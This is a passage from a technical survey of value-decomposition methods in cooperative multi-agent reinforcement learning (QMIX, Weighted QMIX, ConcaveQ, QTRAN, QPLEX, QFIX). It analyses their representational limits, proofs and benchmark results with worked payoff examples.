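With a best payoff of 6, the projection itself picks the wrong joint action. The error with A ranked first is still 288, because the fit matches the best payoff exactly, whatever its value. The error with A ranked last falls to 259.2, because the payoff for joint A is closer to the −12s it has to be averaged with. For a best payoff of r, that error is 0.8(r + 12)², and the two errors are equal when r is about 6.97. Below that value, both agents would learn to avoid A even with a perfect optimiser and unlimited data.

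Raising other payoffs can have the same effect. Tao and colleagues keep the 8 and the −12s but raise the payoff for (B, B) from 0 to 3 and for (C, C) from 0 to 5. The best fit that ranks A first now has a total error of 410. The best fit overall has an error of 326 and peaks at (C, C), so the team earns 5 instead of 8.

The earlier paper *MAVEN* (2019) shows that the loss in reward can grow with team size. It also treats QMIX as a least-squares fit with equal weight on every joint action, and constructs a family of games in which the fit ranks a joint action worth R above the best one, worth R + δ. Its formula allows δ to be as large as R/2 for two agents with three actions each, and about 2.3R for ten such agents, so the best joint action can be worth more than three times the one QMIX picks.

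### Giving better joint actions more weight

The projection tries to be accurate about every joint action, although the agents will only use the best one. Rashid and colleagues proposed to change the weights in the fit and leave the monotonic mixer alone:

Π_w Q = the q in M that minimises Σ w(s, a) ( Q(s, a) − q(s, a) )²

This works without adding any functions to M. If the agents see the full state, then for any joint action M contains a monotonic function that peaks there, so it always contains one that leads to the optimal policy. The weights only have to make the fit produce such a function.

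Under central weighting, the best joint action has weight 1 and every other joint action has weight α, a number between 0 and 1. In the game with a best payoff of 6, the fit with A ranked first makes all its errors on the down-weighted joint actions, so its weighted error is 288α. With A ranked last, the fit has to compromise between the 6, which has full weight, and four −12s, which have weight α each. Its error is 1296α/(1 + 4α). The first error is smaller than the second when

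1 + 4α < 4.5, or α < 0.875

The remaining rankings do no better below that value, so modestly reducing the other weights is enough to recover A. At α = 0.5, for example, the errors are 144 and 216.

Unlike central weighting, optimistic weighting doesn't require knowing the best joint action in advance. It gives weight 1 to any joint action that the current fit undervalues and α to any that it overvalues, because an undervalued joint action might be the best. But some poor joint actions also keep their full weight. In the game with 6, the fit with A ranked first predicts values below 0 for the four joint actions with payoff 0, so their errors count in full. This fit beats those with every other ranking only when α is below 1/7, about 0.14. At that threshold, the closest alternative ranks A first for one agent and last for the other.

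Each weighting comes with a theorem, which says that for a small enough α the weighted projection has its maximum where Q does. The proof for central weighting compares two cases. If the fit peaks at the best joint action, it matches that action's value exactly, and all the remaining error carries the factor α. If it peaks elsewhere, it must undervalue the best joint action by at least Δ, the gap between the best and second-best values, and this error has full weight. The first case has the smaller error whenever

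α < Δ² (1 − γ)² / (R² N)

where R is the difference between the largest and smallest possible reward and N is the number of joint actions. The proof for optimistic weighting arrives at the same bound by a similar comparison.

Under the theorems, a suitable α exists "for any Q", but the bound on α depends on Q through Δ, so no single α is guaranteed to work for all games. The bound is also very conservative. In the one-step game with 6, α must be below 36/(324 × 9), or about 0.012, which is roughly seventy times smaller than central weighting requires. For ten agents with five actions each, a discount factor of 0.99 and a gap as large as the whole range of rewards, the bound is about 10⁻¹¹. In their experiments, Rashid and colleagues used values from 0.1 to 0.75, which the theorems do not cover.

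The proof also has a gap. It relies on the claim that, among the joint actions with the highest fitted value, at least one has a fitted value equal to its true payoff. The last two fits of the matching game contradict this, since three joint actions tie for the highest fitted value at 2/3 and their payoffs are 0, 1 and 1. The gap matters because Tao and colleagues have found a payoff table in which the weighted fit fails to keep the best joint action for every α.

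*ReMIX* (2023) calls both weighting schemes heuristic and instead derives the weights by minimising regret, the return the team loses by following the fitted policy rather than the best one. Relaxing this objective gives the weights in closed form.

### A second value network without the constraint

Weighting makes Q_tot a poor source of targets, because a fit that neglects most joint actions will misjudge their values. Weighted QMIX therefore trains a second network, Q̂, which estimates the same joint value with no monotonicity constraint. Both networks learn from the same target:

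y = r + γ Q̂(s′, â′)

where â′ is the greedy joint action at the next step. The two networks divide the work. Maximising Q̂ directly would mean searching all joint actions, so the utilities nominate a joint action, and Q̂ supplies its value.

Q̂ has its own agent networks, separate from those that choose the actions. They feed into an ordinary network with three hidden layers of 256 units, which also takes the state as input and may use negative weights. Like the mixer, Q̂ is needed only during training.

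In the idealised setting, if the weighted projection always finds the joint action that maximises Q̂, the update to Q̂ is the ordinary Q-learning update, which is a contraction with Q* as its only fixed point. Q̂ then converges to Q*, and the utilities fitted to it give an optimal policy. This result depends on the theorems' conditions on α and the gap.

With neural networks, central weighting needs a further approximation, because finding the best joint action under Q̂ takes too much computation. The algorithm gives a stored joint action full weight if its target y exceeds Q̂'s value for the current greedy joint action, or if it is the greedy joint action. Rashid and colleagues call this version CW-QMIX. The optimistic version, OW-QMIX, gives full weight when y exceeds Q_tot. They compare the optimistic rule to hysteretic Q-learning, an older method in which independent learners lower their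 estimates more slowly than they raise them. In both versions of QMIX, y comes from a single recorded outcome, so in a task with random rewards a mediocre joint action can receive full weight after a lucky result.

They also place QTRAN, which Son and colleagues introduced alongside the 3×3 game, in this scheme. QTRAN also learns an unrestricted joint value. It fits a plain sum of utilities to that value, giving full weight to the greedy joint action, some weight to joint actions that the sum undervalues, and none to those it overvalues.

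The second network is still common background in the field. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Weighted QMIX in terms of this network, as a response to the limited range of functions a monotonic mixer can represent.

### Predator-prey and StarCraft

The first test in the Weighted QMIX paper was a predator-prey task in which eight agents hunt prey on a grid, each seeing only part of it. The team gets a reward of 10 when two agents capture prey together, and loses 2 when an agent tries alone. QMIX never reached a positive return. QPLEX, which places no monotonic restriction on the joint value, also failed, as did two methods that train policies against an unrestricted joint value. Both versions of Weighted QMIX solved the task with α = 0.1, and learned it faster than QTRAN.

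Neither of its two additions was enough alone. QMIX failed both with the second network but equal weights and with the weights but no second network. An accurate joint value helps little if the utilities are fitted to it in the wrong way. The second failure suggests that the weights need better targets than Q_tot provides.

Later experiments suggest that QMIX's failure here is less fundamental than it first appeared. Tao and colleagues found that QMIX learned to capture prey at this penalty if the exploration rate ε fell over a million steps instead of 50,000, or stayed at 1 throughout training. With a penalty of 5, QMIX failed under every schedule, and so did Weighted QMIX.

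The condition for relative overgeneralisation under random play, r < (k − 2)c, predicts this pattern. For two agents next to a prey, with k = 6 actions each and a reward r of 10, the condition holds only when the penalty c is above 2.5. At a penalty of 2, random play favours capturing, so an agent learns the wrong action only if its partner stops trying to capture before the agent has learned to. At a penalty of 5, the agents learn from random play not to try.

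Under the exact projection, with the same two agents and a penalty of 5, the best fit that ranks capturing first has an error of 178.6, against 204.5 for the best fit that ranks it last. An exact optimiser would therefore choose to capture, whereas QMIX trained on purely random play did not. The full task has more agents and many other situations, so this comparison is only suggestive. But it supports the same conclusion as the 3×3 game, that some failures researchers attribute to the limits of monotonic functions occur because training does not find the best monotonic function.

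On the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, Rashid and colleagues mainly tested whether weighting helps when agents explore more, since exploration fills the data QMIX fits with poor joint actions. On two of the easier maps, one with eight units on each side and the other with five marines against six, they extended the period over which ε declines from 50,000 steps to a million. Both versions of Weighted QMIX clearly beat all the other methods there. On a map with 24 agents, they won under either schedule, whereas QMIX performed poorly under the longer one. On a very hard map, with six units against eight, only Weighted QMIX with the longer schedule learned a good policy.

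Results differed on two other very hard maps. On one, extra exploration helped no method, and QMIX almost solved the map anyway. On the other, where six units face 24, only QMIX with the longer schedule won any battles. Weighted QMIX improved greatly there after a change to the design of Q̂, which suggests that this second network had been limiting its performance.

The best α was also much higher than in predator-prey. After trying 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.75, they settled on 0.75 for the central version and 0.5 for the optimistic one. Performance dropped considerably when α was too low, although the theorems imply that α should be small. A small α protects the best joint action in the fit, but it also discards most of the information in the data.

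When Tao and colleagues reran the comparison in 2026, Weighted QMIX did well on the 24-agent map but poorly on two others, and often did worse than plain QMIX. They offer three reasons. First, Q̂ barely distinguished between actions, because information about actions made up a small part of its input. Second, agents that explore independently mostly produce data close to their current joint action, and the weights then discount the poor results around it, which entrenches that choice. Third, down-weighting wastes samples. On one map, they redesigned Q̂ and made the agents explore jointly, and concluded that these factors account for the gap. However, they used α = 0.1 on every task, well below the values Rashid and colleagues chose for StarCraft, so their results probably understate what the method can do.

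Weighting may also have little to correct in StarCraft. Tao and colleagues point out that most of the reward comes from damaging enemy units, and that one agent's action in one step changes the total only slightly. In their example, two agents do best by attacking the same enemy. The payoffs are non-monotonic, but the best target also has the highest average payoff, so an equal-weight fit finds it.

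### Do monotonic functions miss most of the maxima?

The examples so far each concern a single payoff table. In *ConcaveQ*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023) argue that the share of all situations in which a monotonic fit can pick the right joint action shrinks towards zero as teams and action sets grow.

In their model, each of n agents sees its own local state, one of |S| possibilities, and has |A| actions. The joint state is the combination of all the local states. They assume that the best joint actions are spread uniformly over the joint states, so that an agent's own local state says nothing about what it should do. For large enough n, the expected share of joint states in which a monotonic function has the right maximum is then at most

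(e + 1)/|A| × δⁿ⁻¹

where e is about 2.718 and δ is some constant between 0 and 1.

Suppose there are four agents, each with ten local states and five actions. For any one local state of agent 1, its teammates can be in 1,000 combinations of states. Agent 1 cannot tell these combinations apart, so it must choose the same action in all of them. Each action is right in about 200 of the combinations, so whichever one agent 1 chooses is wrong about four times in five. By chance, some action will be right in more than an even share of the combinations. Treating combinations as balls and actions as bins, a standard probability bound shows that the expected share for the most frequently correct action is at most (e + 1)/|A|. The same reasoning for the other agents gives the remaining factors. If the agents' best actions are independent, all four agents choose correctly in roughly one joint state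 in 625.

The proof mistakenly sets δ to the smallest of the later agents' probabilities of being right given that the earlier agents were right, but an upper bound needs the largest.

A more serious problem is that the proof relies only on each agent choosing from its own local state, not on monotonicity. The bound therefore applies equally to VDN, to mixers that can represent every joint value satisfying IGM, and to the separate policies that ConcaveQ's own agents follow. It describes a shrinking share of situations that agents can handle without seeing each other's states, assuming their own states are uninformative. If every agent saw the full state, a monotonic function could peak at the right joint action in every situation.

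ConcaveQ replaces the monotonic mixer with a concave one, a function that curves downwards like a dome and may fall when a utility rises. This does extend what the mixer can represent. With utilities of 1 for A and 0 for B and C, the concave function

Q_tot = 4(Q_1 + Q_2) − 16 |Q_1 − Q_2|

reproduces the 3×3 game exactly. The price is IGM, since the greedy joint action need not maximise a concave Q_tot. During training, ConcaveQ starts from the greedy joint action and then goes through the agents one at a time, changing an agent's action whenever that raises Q_tot. For execution, each agent has a separately trained policy.

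Li and colleagues say that concavity makes this search reach the best joint action, but the 3×3 game is a counterexample. If A has a utility of 0 and the other actions have a utility of 1, the concave function 8 − 4(Q_1 + Q_2) − 16 |Q_1 − Q_2| also reproduces the payoffs exactly. Each agent's greedy action is then B or C, and the joint action is worth 0. If one agent switches to A, the value drops to −12. Because the search changes one agent's action at a time, it stops where it began and never reaches the best joint action, in which both agents choose A for a payoff of 8.

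In Li and colleagues' experiments, with three runs per method, only ConcaveQ and Weighted QMIX earned high rewards in predator-prey at penalties of 0.5, 1.5 and 2, and ConcaveQ learned faster. ConcaveQ also outperformed the other methods on almost all of six hard StarCraft maps. These results do not isolate the effect of the concave mixer, because ConcaveQ also uses Weighted QMIX's second network and optimistic weights, with α = 0.5, and trains its policies to explore. On one map, Li and colleagues replaced the concave mixer with a monotonic one and kept everything else the same. The main difference they describe is that the monotonic version started more slowly.

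## Mixers that can represent every consistent value function

Weighted QMIX keeps the monotonic mixer but changes how it is fitted. ConcaveQ changes the mixer and loses the IGM guarantee. A third option is to drop monotonicity and keep the guarantee. This is possible in the 3×3 game because suitable utilities satisfy IGM for its payoffs, even though no monotonic mixer can reproduce those payoffs. An IGM-complete mixer can represent every joint value function that satisfies IGM, and no others.

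QTRAN works toward this goal with penalties during training, and QPLEX builds agreement into the mixer. QFIX reduces QPLEX's idea to one short formula.

### QTRAN's transformed sum

Son and colleagues designed QTRAN to train two estimates of the team's value. One is a joint value Q̂ with no monotonicity constraint, like the second network in Weighted QMIX. The other, which they call the transformed joint value S, is the plain sum of the utilities, as in VDN. S can be inaccurate as long as it peaks at the same joint action as Q̂, because the greedy joint action always maximises S.

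Let â be the greedy joint action. QTRAN aims for two conditions:

S(h, â) + V(h) = Q̂(h, â)

S(h, a) + V(h) ≥ Q̂(h, a) for every other joint action a

The correction V(h) depends on the joint history but not on the actions. It is included because each utility depends on only one agent's history, so a sum of utilities cannot in general match a value that depends on the joint history.

The conditions make S + V a kind of roof over Q̂ that touches it at the greedy joint action. Agreement follows in one line:

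Q̂(h, a) ≤ S(h, a) + V(h) ≤ S(h, â) + V(h) = Q̂(h, â)

The first step uses the inequality condition, the second holds because â maximises the sum, and the last uses the equality condition. So no joint action has a higher Q̂ than the greedy one.

In the theorem, V(h) is the maximum of Q̂ over joint actions, minus S(h, â), so the equality condition alone implies that â maximises Q̂. But computing that maximum would require the search over joint actions that value decomposition is meant to avoid, so the algorithm learns V with a network. A learned V can satisfy the equality for any greedy joint action, so the inequality is needed to ensure that â maximises Q̂.

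Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

L_td = ( Q̂(h, a) − r − γ Q̂(h′, â′) )²

L_opt = ( S(h, â) + V(h) − Q̂(h, â) )²

L_nopt = ( min[ S(h, a) + V(h) − Q̂(h, a), 0 ] )²

L_td trains Q̂ the way Weighted QMIX trains its second network. The other two losses penalise violations of the equality and the inequality, and they adjust the utilities and V while holding Q̂ fixed. The algorithm evaluates L_opt at the greedy joint action for every stored history, whatever the agents did there, because exploring agents rarely take it.

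L_nopt is zero wherever the sum is too high. This asymmetry is what rescues action A in the 3×3 game. In a least-squares fit, the −12s drag down the utility of A. In QTRAN, a sum that overvalues those joint actions produces no correction, whereas a sum that undervalues the joint A raises both agents' utilities for it. After 20,000 steps of random play, agent 1's utilities were 3.84 for A, −2.06 for B and −2.25 for C, and agent 2's were 4.16, 2.29 and 2.29. They add up to this table:

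| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 8.00 | 6.13 | 6.12 |
| Agent 1 plays B | 2.10 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Agent 1 plays C | 1.92 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The sum exactly equals the payoff when both agents play A, and is at or above the payoff for every other joint action. It is about 18 too high when only agent 1 plays A. Q̂ had learned the payoffs almost perfectly.

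### Are QTRAN's conditions necessary?

Son and colleagues also state that the conditions are necessary "under an affine transformation". They argue that if utilities satisfy IGM for Q̂, multiplying them by a small enough positive number makes the conditions hold. Baisero and colleagues object that this shows only that a suitable rescaling exists, whereas necessary conditions would have to hold for all utilities that satisfy IGM.

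In the 3×3 game, suppose each agent gives A a utility of t and the other actions 0. These utilities satisfy IGM for any positive t. The equality condition gives V = 8 − 2t, so the inequality requires 8 − 2t ≥ 0 when both agents play B. The conditions therefore fail for any t above 4, although the agents still choose A.

Son and colleagues' weaker result is still useful for an agent that only has to act, since it means that suitable utilities exist within QTRAN's conditions. But others have repeated the stronger claim. In *TVDO*, Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) describe QTRAN's conditions as sufficient and necessary with an extra limitation, which they say their own method removes. Their theorem requires the agents' highest utilities to sum to exactly the highest joint value. Adding a constant to one agent's utilities breaks this requirement without changing any agent's choice, so their condition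 is not necessary for IGM either.

### Why penalties do not guarantee agreement

Unlike VDN and QMIX, QTRAN satisfies IGM only to the extent that training has driven the penalties down. If the equality is off by e at the greedy joint action, and the inequality falls short by d at some other joint action, then the chain of inequalities above becomes

Q̂(h, a) ≤ Q̂(h, â) + e + d

In the 3×3 game, the best payoff is 8 above the next best, so small errors do no harm. When good and mediocre joint actions differ only slightly in value, as they often do in StarCraft, errors of the same size can change which one the agents choose. The losses are also averaged over stored experience, so they can be low even when the conditions fail at particular joint actions.

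Son and colleagues found their inequality too loose. In a game with 21 actions per agent, QTRAN learned the right joint action, but its sum was only slightly lower for most other joint actions. Their stricter variant, QTRAN-alt, requires that if all agents but one keep their actions fixed, the gap between S + V and Q̂ must be zero for at least one action of the remaining agent. This separated good joint actions from bad ones much more clearly. In a predator-prey task with four agents and a penalty of 1.5 for hunting alone, the original QTRAN never reached a positive reward, while QTRAN-alt was still improving after ten million steps.

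Son and colleagues say that utilities meeting the stricter condition exist for any factorisable task. This is true with two agents but can fail with three. Suppose three agents have two actions each, and the joint value falls by 1 if one agent departs from the best joint action and by 10 if two or three do. The inequality limits the drop in each agent's utility to 1. When agents 2 and 3 both depart, the sum of utilities falls by at most 2 if agent 1 stays and 3 if it departs, while the joint value falls by 10. The gap is at least 7 for either of agent 1's actions, so it can't reach zero as the condition requires. QTRAN-alt can reduce its penalty in such a game but can't eliminate it.

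In *QPLEX*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020) compared seven methods on 17 StarCraft battle scenarios, and QTRAN had the lowest average win rate. They suggest that its soft constraints are the cause. Under epsilon-greedy exploration, the agents' own greedy choices generate most of the training data, so utilities that disagree with the joint value also lead to worse data. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) similarly concludes that QTRAN can beat VDN and QMIX on some tasks but often loses to newer methods.

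In a follow-up called QTRAN++, Son and colleagues offer a different diagnosis. When the transformed value is too high everywhere, the original losses lower it only at the greedy joint action. QTRAN++ adds constraints at other stored joint actions. If a stored action's Q̂ is at least as high as the greedy action's, the transformed value must equal the stored action's Q̂. Otherwise, it must lie between the two Q̂ values. QTRAN++ also adjusts Q̂ towards the transformed value, so that Q̂ does not settle on values that the utilities cannot track.

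QTRAN++ had the best results in a comparison with five other methods on ten StarCraft scenarios. It still relies on penalties, so soft constraints alone cannot explain QTRAN's failure on StarCraft. However, QTRAN++ also replaced QTRAN's plain sum with several monotonic mixers and made Q̂ partly monotonic. Both changes push the utilities towards agreement by design.

### QPLEX and advantages

Wang and colleagues wanted a guarantee that holds throughout training, as QMIX's does. They restated IGM in terms of advantages. An action's advantage is how far its utility falls below the agent's best:

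A_i(h_i, a_i) = Q_i(h_i, a_i) − max Q_i(h_i, ·)

An agent's advantage is its value for an action minus its maximum value over all actions, so it is zero for the agent's best action and negative for any worse one. The joint advantage A_tot is likewise the joint value minus its maximum. IGM then constrains only which actions have zero advantage, and the negative advantages can be any size.

QPLEX uses this freedom in its mixer:

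Q_tot(h, a) = Σ_i V_i(h) + Σ_i λ_i(h, a) w_i(h) A_i(h_i, a_i)

Here V_i(h) is agent i's highest utility, scaled by w_i(h) and shifted, where both the scale and the shift may depend on the joint history. The weights w_i and λ_i are always positive. If every agent takes its best action, all the advantages are zero and Q_tot equals the sum of the V_i. If any agent takes a worse action, at least one term is negative and none is positive, so Q_tot is lower. This is true for any positive weights, so IGM holds from the first training step.

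QPLEX lets λ_i depend on the whole joint action, which drops the requirement in the proof for monotonic mixing that the function be the same for every joint action being compared. When an agent departs from its best action, the joint value can therefore fall a lot with one partner action and only a little with another. The same weights would break IGM if they multiplied the utilities directly. With utilities of 1 for A and 0.5 for B, for example, a weight of 10 on B would lift it above A. Multiplying advantages avoids this because the best action's advantage is zero, and no weight can change it.

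The training target also remains easy to compute. The highest joint value at the next step is the sum of the V_i, so finding it requires neither a search nor the weights λ_i.

To show that the mixer is complete, Wang and colleagues take any joint value and utilities that satisfy IGM and construct weights that reproduce them. Their formula assigns each agent an equal share, 1/n, of the joint advantage. When some agents take their best action, their advantages are zero, so no weight can produce their shares, and the remaining shares don't add up to the joint advantage. In the 3×3 game, when agent 1 plays A and agent 2 plays B, the formula gives a joint value of 8 − 10 = −2 instead of −12. An appendix to the QFIX paper repeats the formula. Dividing the joint advantage among only the agents that depart from their best actions fixes the proof, so the mixer is still complete.

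On uniformly random data from the 3×3 game, QPLEX learned a value of 8.0 when both agents played A, between −12.2 and −12.1 when only one did, and 0 when neither did. Wang and colleagues also tried a harder version where the reward is 6 instead of 0 when both agents play B or both play C. QPLEX, QTRAN and Weighted QMIX found the best joint action in this version, but VDN and QMIX did not. However, completeness does not guarantee this outcome from every starting point, as Tao and colleagues found that QPLEX can settle on a suboptimal joint action and stay there.

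Greater expressiveness can also keep value estimates from diverging, a benefit separate from choosing the right action in a single game. In another experiment, two agents, each with two actions, move between two states for 100 steps, and only one joint action in one of the states earns a reward. On purely random data, the joint values of VDN and QMIX grew without limit, because neither could match its targets and Q-learning fed the resulting errors into the next round of targets. QPLEX, QTRAN and Weighted QMIX converged to the right values.

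On the 17 StarCraft scenarios, with six runs per method, QPLEX's average win rate was at least ten percentage points above every other method's. The most informative comparison is with Qatten, whose mixer is QPLEX's with every λ_i set to 1. QPLEX's lead over Qatten therefore comes from the learned λ_i, which make its mixer complete, or at least from the extra network that computes them. Wang and colleagues designed three of the 17 scenarios, including the one where QPLEX's lead was above 30 points.

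### The general form

Baisero and colleagues asked which parts of QPLEX make it complete. They started with the conditions that Wang and colleagues give as equivalent to IGM. At every joint action that maximises the joint value, the joint advantage and all the individual advantages must be zero. At every other joint action, the joint advantage must be negative and each individual advantage must be zero or negative.

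These conditions allow a case that violates IGM. Take two agents with actions 0 and 1, and let both actions have an advantage of zero for both agents. Let the joint advantage be

A_tot(a_1, a_2) = −(a_1 − a_2)²

It is zero when the actions match and −1 when they differ, so every stated condition holds. But each agent is indifferent between its actions, so all four joint actions count as greedy, including the two mismatched ones, as in the matching game.

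The conditions omit the requirement that the joint advantage be zero when every individual advantage is zero. With this addition, IGM reduces to the statement that the joint advantage is zero exactly when all the individual advantages are zero. QPLEX's mixer always had this property, so the mistake in the stated conditions did not affect the method.

Baisero and colleagues then write down the simplest function with this property:

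Q_tot(h, a) = w(h, a) f(u_1, …, u_n) + b(h)

Here u_i is agent i's advantage for its part of the joint action. The weight w can be any positive function of the joint history and joint action, and b can be any function of the joint history. The function f must be zero when all its inputs are zero and negative otherwise. The sum of the advantages is enough for f.

The proof that this form is IGM-complete has two halves. The first shows that the form always satisfies IGM. When every agent takes a best action, all the advantages are zero, so f is zero and Q_tot equals b(h). In any other joint action, at least one advantage is negative, so f is negative. Because f is multiplied by a positive weight, Q_tot is then below b(h). The joint actions that maximise Q_tot are therefore exactly the combinations of the agents' best actions.

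For the other half, take any joint value Q and utilities that satisfy IGM. Set b(h) to the maximum of Q at h. Wherever f is not zero, set

w(h, a) = ( Q(h, a) − b(h) ) / f(u_1, …, u_n)

and choose any positive weight where f is zero. When f is not zero, some agent is not taking a best action, so by IGM the joint action does not maximise Q and the numerator is negative. The denominator is negative too, which makes w positive, as required. Substituting w and b into the formula returns Q(h, a). When f is zero, the joint action does maximise Q, and the formula returns b(h), which is again the right value.

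Three numbers are enough to represent the 3×3 game. Suppose A has an advantage of 0 for both agents, and B and C each have an advantage of −1. With f as the sum, b is 8, and w is 20 when only one agent departs from A and 4 when both do.

| Joint action | f | w | w × f + b | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both play A | 0 | any | 8 | 8 |
| One plays A | −1 | 20 | −20 + 8 | −12 |
| Neither plays A | −2 | 4 | −8 + 8 | 0 |

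The weight falls from 20 to 4 when the second agent also leaves A, so the joint value rises from −12 to 0 even though an agent's utility has dropped. No monotonic mixer allows this.

The formula still cannot represent the matching game exactly, because the game's two best joint actions violate the set version of IGM, but it can come arbitrarily close. If both agents rank A first, a tiny weight for both choosing B puts the value of that joint action just below the value of both choosing A. In one-step games like these, an IGM-complete mixer can therefore approximate any payoff table. IGM restricts the joint value only when agents have partial views, since an agent must then take the same action in all the situations it cannot tell apart.

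Neural networks that supply w and b can only approximate the functions in the proof. The weights in the proof may be discontinuous, so the theorem that Wang and colleagues cite, which covers continuous functions, does not apply. Baisero and colleagues use a weaker theorem that covers all measurable functions, which exclude only pathological cases. They also stress that IGM-completeness removes one source of poor choices but does not guarantee convergence or optimal behaviour.

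### What the freedom costs

Monotonic mixing requires the joint value to follow each agent's entire ranking of its actions, whereas an IGM-complete mixer requires only that the joint value be highest when every agent takes its own best action.

The table of joint values that QMIX could not represent, because agent 1's ranking of B and C depended on its partner, shows what this means. Give agent 2 advantages of 0 for A and −1 for B, and give agent 1 an advantage of 0 for A. Agent 1's other two advantages can be −1 for B and −2 for C, or the reverse. Either choice reproduces the table exactly, with these weights:

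| Agent 1, agent 2 | Joint value | Weight if agent 1 ranks B above C | Weight if agent 1 ranks C above B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 10 | any | any |
| A, B | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| B, A | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| B, B | 1 | 4.5 | 3 |
| C, A | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| C, B | 2 | 2.67 | 4 |

In this table, neither ranking of B and C is right for both of agent 2's actions, so the utilities can reasonably rank them either way. But even if C beat B whatever agent 2 did, utilities that ranked B above C could still fit the values perfectly. A perfect fit therefore identifies each agent's best action but not the order of the others.

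This doesn't affect agents that always take their best action. Epsilon-greedy exploration doesn't use the lower ranks either, since it picks exploratory actions at random. It matters for stochastic policies that turn all of an agent's utilities into probabilities, because they may then give a bad action a higher probability than a mediocre one.

### From the formula to a trainable mixer

QFIX applies the formula to an existing method, either VDN (QFIX-sum) or QMIX (QFIX-mono). It uses that method's joint advantage as f, which is valid because both methods satisfy IGM, and adds small networks to compute w and b. A third version, QFIX-lin, gives each agent its own weight, as QPLEX does.

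The versions that Baisero and colleagues tested, called Q+FIX, rewrite the same functions as a correction to the original method:

Q_tot(h, a) = Q_base(h, a) + w(h, a) A_base(h, a) + b(h)

Q_base and A_base are the joint value and joint advantage of VDN or QMIX, and w now only has to stay above −1. When w and b are zero, the mixer is the original VDN or QMIX mixer. This form can't represent any new value functions, but it performed much better.

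It also allows a technique that QPLEX already used, which is to treat A_base in the correction term as a constant when computing how to change the utilities. The training signal then reaches the utilities only through Q_base. In the version built on VDN, each update therefore pushes the utilities of the chosen actions equally, as in VDN, and the correction affects them only by changing the size and sign of the error. Nobody fully understands why this helps. Wang and colleagues relate it to the stability of the maximum used to compute advantages. Baisero and colleagues suspect that extreme weights would otherwise distort the signal, since a w near −1 almost removes the part that depends on the actions and a very large w makes that part dominate.

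### Experiments with QFIX

Baisero and colleagues first tested Q+FIX on SMACv2, a successor to SMAC that randomizes the unit types in each battle. They combined StarCraft's three races (Protoss, Terran and Zerg) with battles of 5, 10 or 20 units a side, which gave nine scenarios. They trained each method five times per scenario, for ten million steps each time.

Measured by return, which the methods train to maximise, VDN was not competitive overall, and adding the correction raised it to about QPLEX's level. QMIX often learned quickly at first but reached a lower final return than the best methods in six scenarios. Its corrected version often kept the fast start and finished higher. QPLEX did very well in four scenarios, fell behind in three, and was unstable in the other two. The Q+FIX versions avoided this instability and were slightly ahead of QPLEX on average, even by a measure that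 ignores the best and worst runs.

The ranking of the older methods depends on the measure. QPLEX has the highest final return, followed by QMIX and then VDN, but it wins the smallest share of battles, while QMIX and VDN win about the same share. SMACv2's rewards evidently do not track winning very closely. The Q+FIX versions did at least about as well as the older methods on both measures, so their result is more convincing than the ranking of the older methods.

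QFIX also showed that a complete form does not need a large mixer. The table gives each mixer's parameter count for the Protoss scenarios, excluding the agents' own networks.

| Mixer | 5 units a side | 10 units a side | 20 units a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 38,000 | 83,000 | 201,000 |
| QPLEX | 135,000 | 326,000 | 882,000 |
| Q+FIX-sum | 20,000 | 50,000 | 138,000 |
| Q+FIX-mono | 54,000 | 180,000 | 743,000 |
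| Q+FIX-lin | 21,000 | 51,000 | 140,000 |

Two of the three versions use far fewer parameters. The third, Q+FIX-mono, contains a QMIX mixer, so it is always bigger than QMIX. To check whether size explained its better results, Baisero and colleagues trained an enlarged QMIX and a reduced Q+FIX-mono on the six scenarios with 5 or 10 units a side. With 5 Protoss units, the enlarged QMIX had 166,000 parameters and the reduced Q+FIX-mono had 29,000. Each performed much like its normal-sized version, so the extra parameters did not explain Q+FIX-mono's better results.

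These results are weaker evidence about completeness than they seem, because all the SMACv2 mixers computed their weights from the global state instead of the agents' histories, to match the standard implementations. *On Stateful Value Factorization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that QPLEX still satisfies IGM when the state enters its weights, but with weights that depend on the state alone, neither QPLEX nor QFIX is IGM-complete. The experiments instead support the value of weights that depend on the joint action.

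The other benchmark, Overcooked, is a cooperative cooking game in which every agent sees the full state, so the Q+FIX mixers lose nothing by using that state. The main comparison covers three kitchen layouts, with 20 runs per method. All methods handled the easiest layout, Coordination Ring. The corrected methods gained most in the two harder layouts, Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where the version built on QMIX did best. Baisero and colleagues did not run QPLEX here because the software had no implementation of it and adding one would have exceeded their budget.

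Overcooked rewards efficient teamwork, but agents can complete its tasks while acting fairly independently. Plain VDN did relatively well, and QMIX did worse than VDN, although it can represent every joint value function that VDN can. Being able to represent more functions was therefore not enough to improve play in Overcooked, and some of Q+FIX's advantage may come from how its correction changes training.

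## Whether training reaches the right joint action

An IGM-complete mixer can reproduce the payoffs of the 3×3 game with utilities that lead both agents to A, but training may not find that solution from its starting point. The loss changes as the agents' choices change, so a poor choice can produce data and weights that keep the agents making that choice. Even when the loss is fixed, gradient descent can stop at a local minimum.

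### Stable points

Tao and colleagues point out that the loss in value decomposition contains quantities that depend on the current greedy joint action, although gradient descent treats them as constants. Under epsilon-greedy exploration, QMIX trains mostly on joint actions close to the greedy one. Weighted QMIX assigns weights by comparing joint actions with the greedy one, and QPLEX measures every advantage relative to it. When an agent's highest-utility action changes, these quantities change abruptly, and training continues on a different loss.

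They model training as a repeated procedure:

1. Take the current greedy joint action and hold fixed everything in the loss that depends on it.
2. Minimise the loss.
3. Find the greedy joint action of the new utilities and return to step 1.

A joint action is a stable point if the procedure returns the same joint action when started from it. Sometimes several fits minimise the loss equally well. The stable point is strong if all of them return that joint action, and weak if only some do.

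In the predator-prey task, plain QMIX can keep agents on a bad joint action. Suppose two agents stand next to a prey. Each has six actions, a joint capture earns a reward of 10, and a lone attempt incurs a penalty of 2. If neither agent currently tries to capture and ε is 0.05, each tries about once in 120 steps. The data contains a lone attempt about once in 60 steps, but a joint capture only once in 14,400. A monotonic fit that ranks capturing last gets the value of a joint capture badly wrong, but this adds only about 0.010 to the average squared error. A fit that ranks capturing first must value lone attempts at least as highly as not trying, which adds about 0.065. The first fit has the lower error, so the agents keep avoiding the prey.

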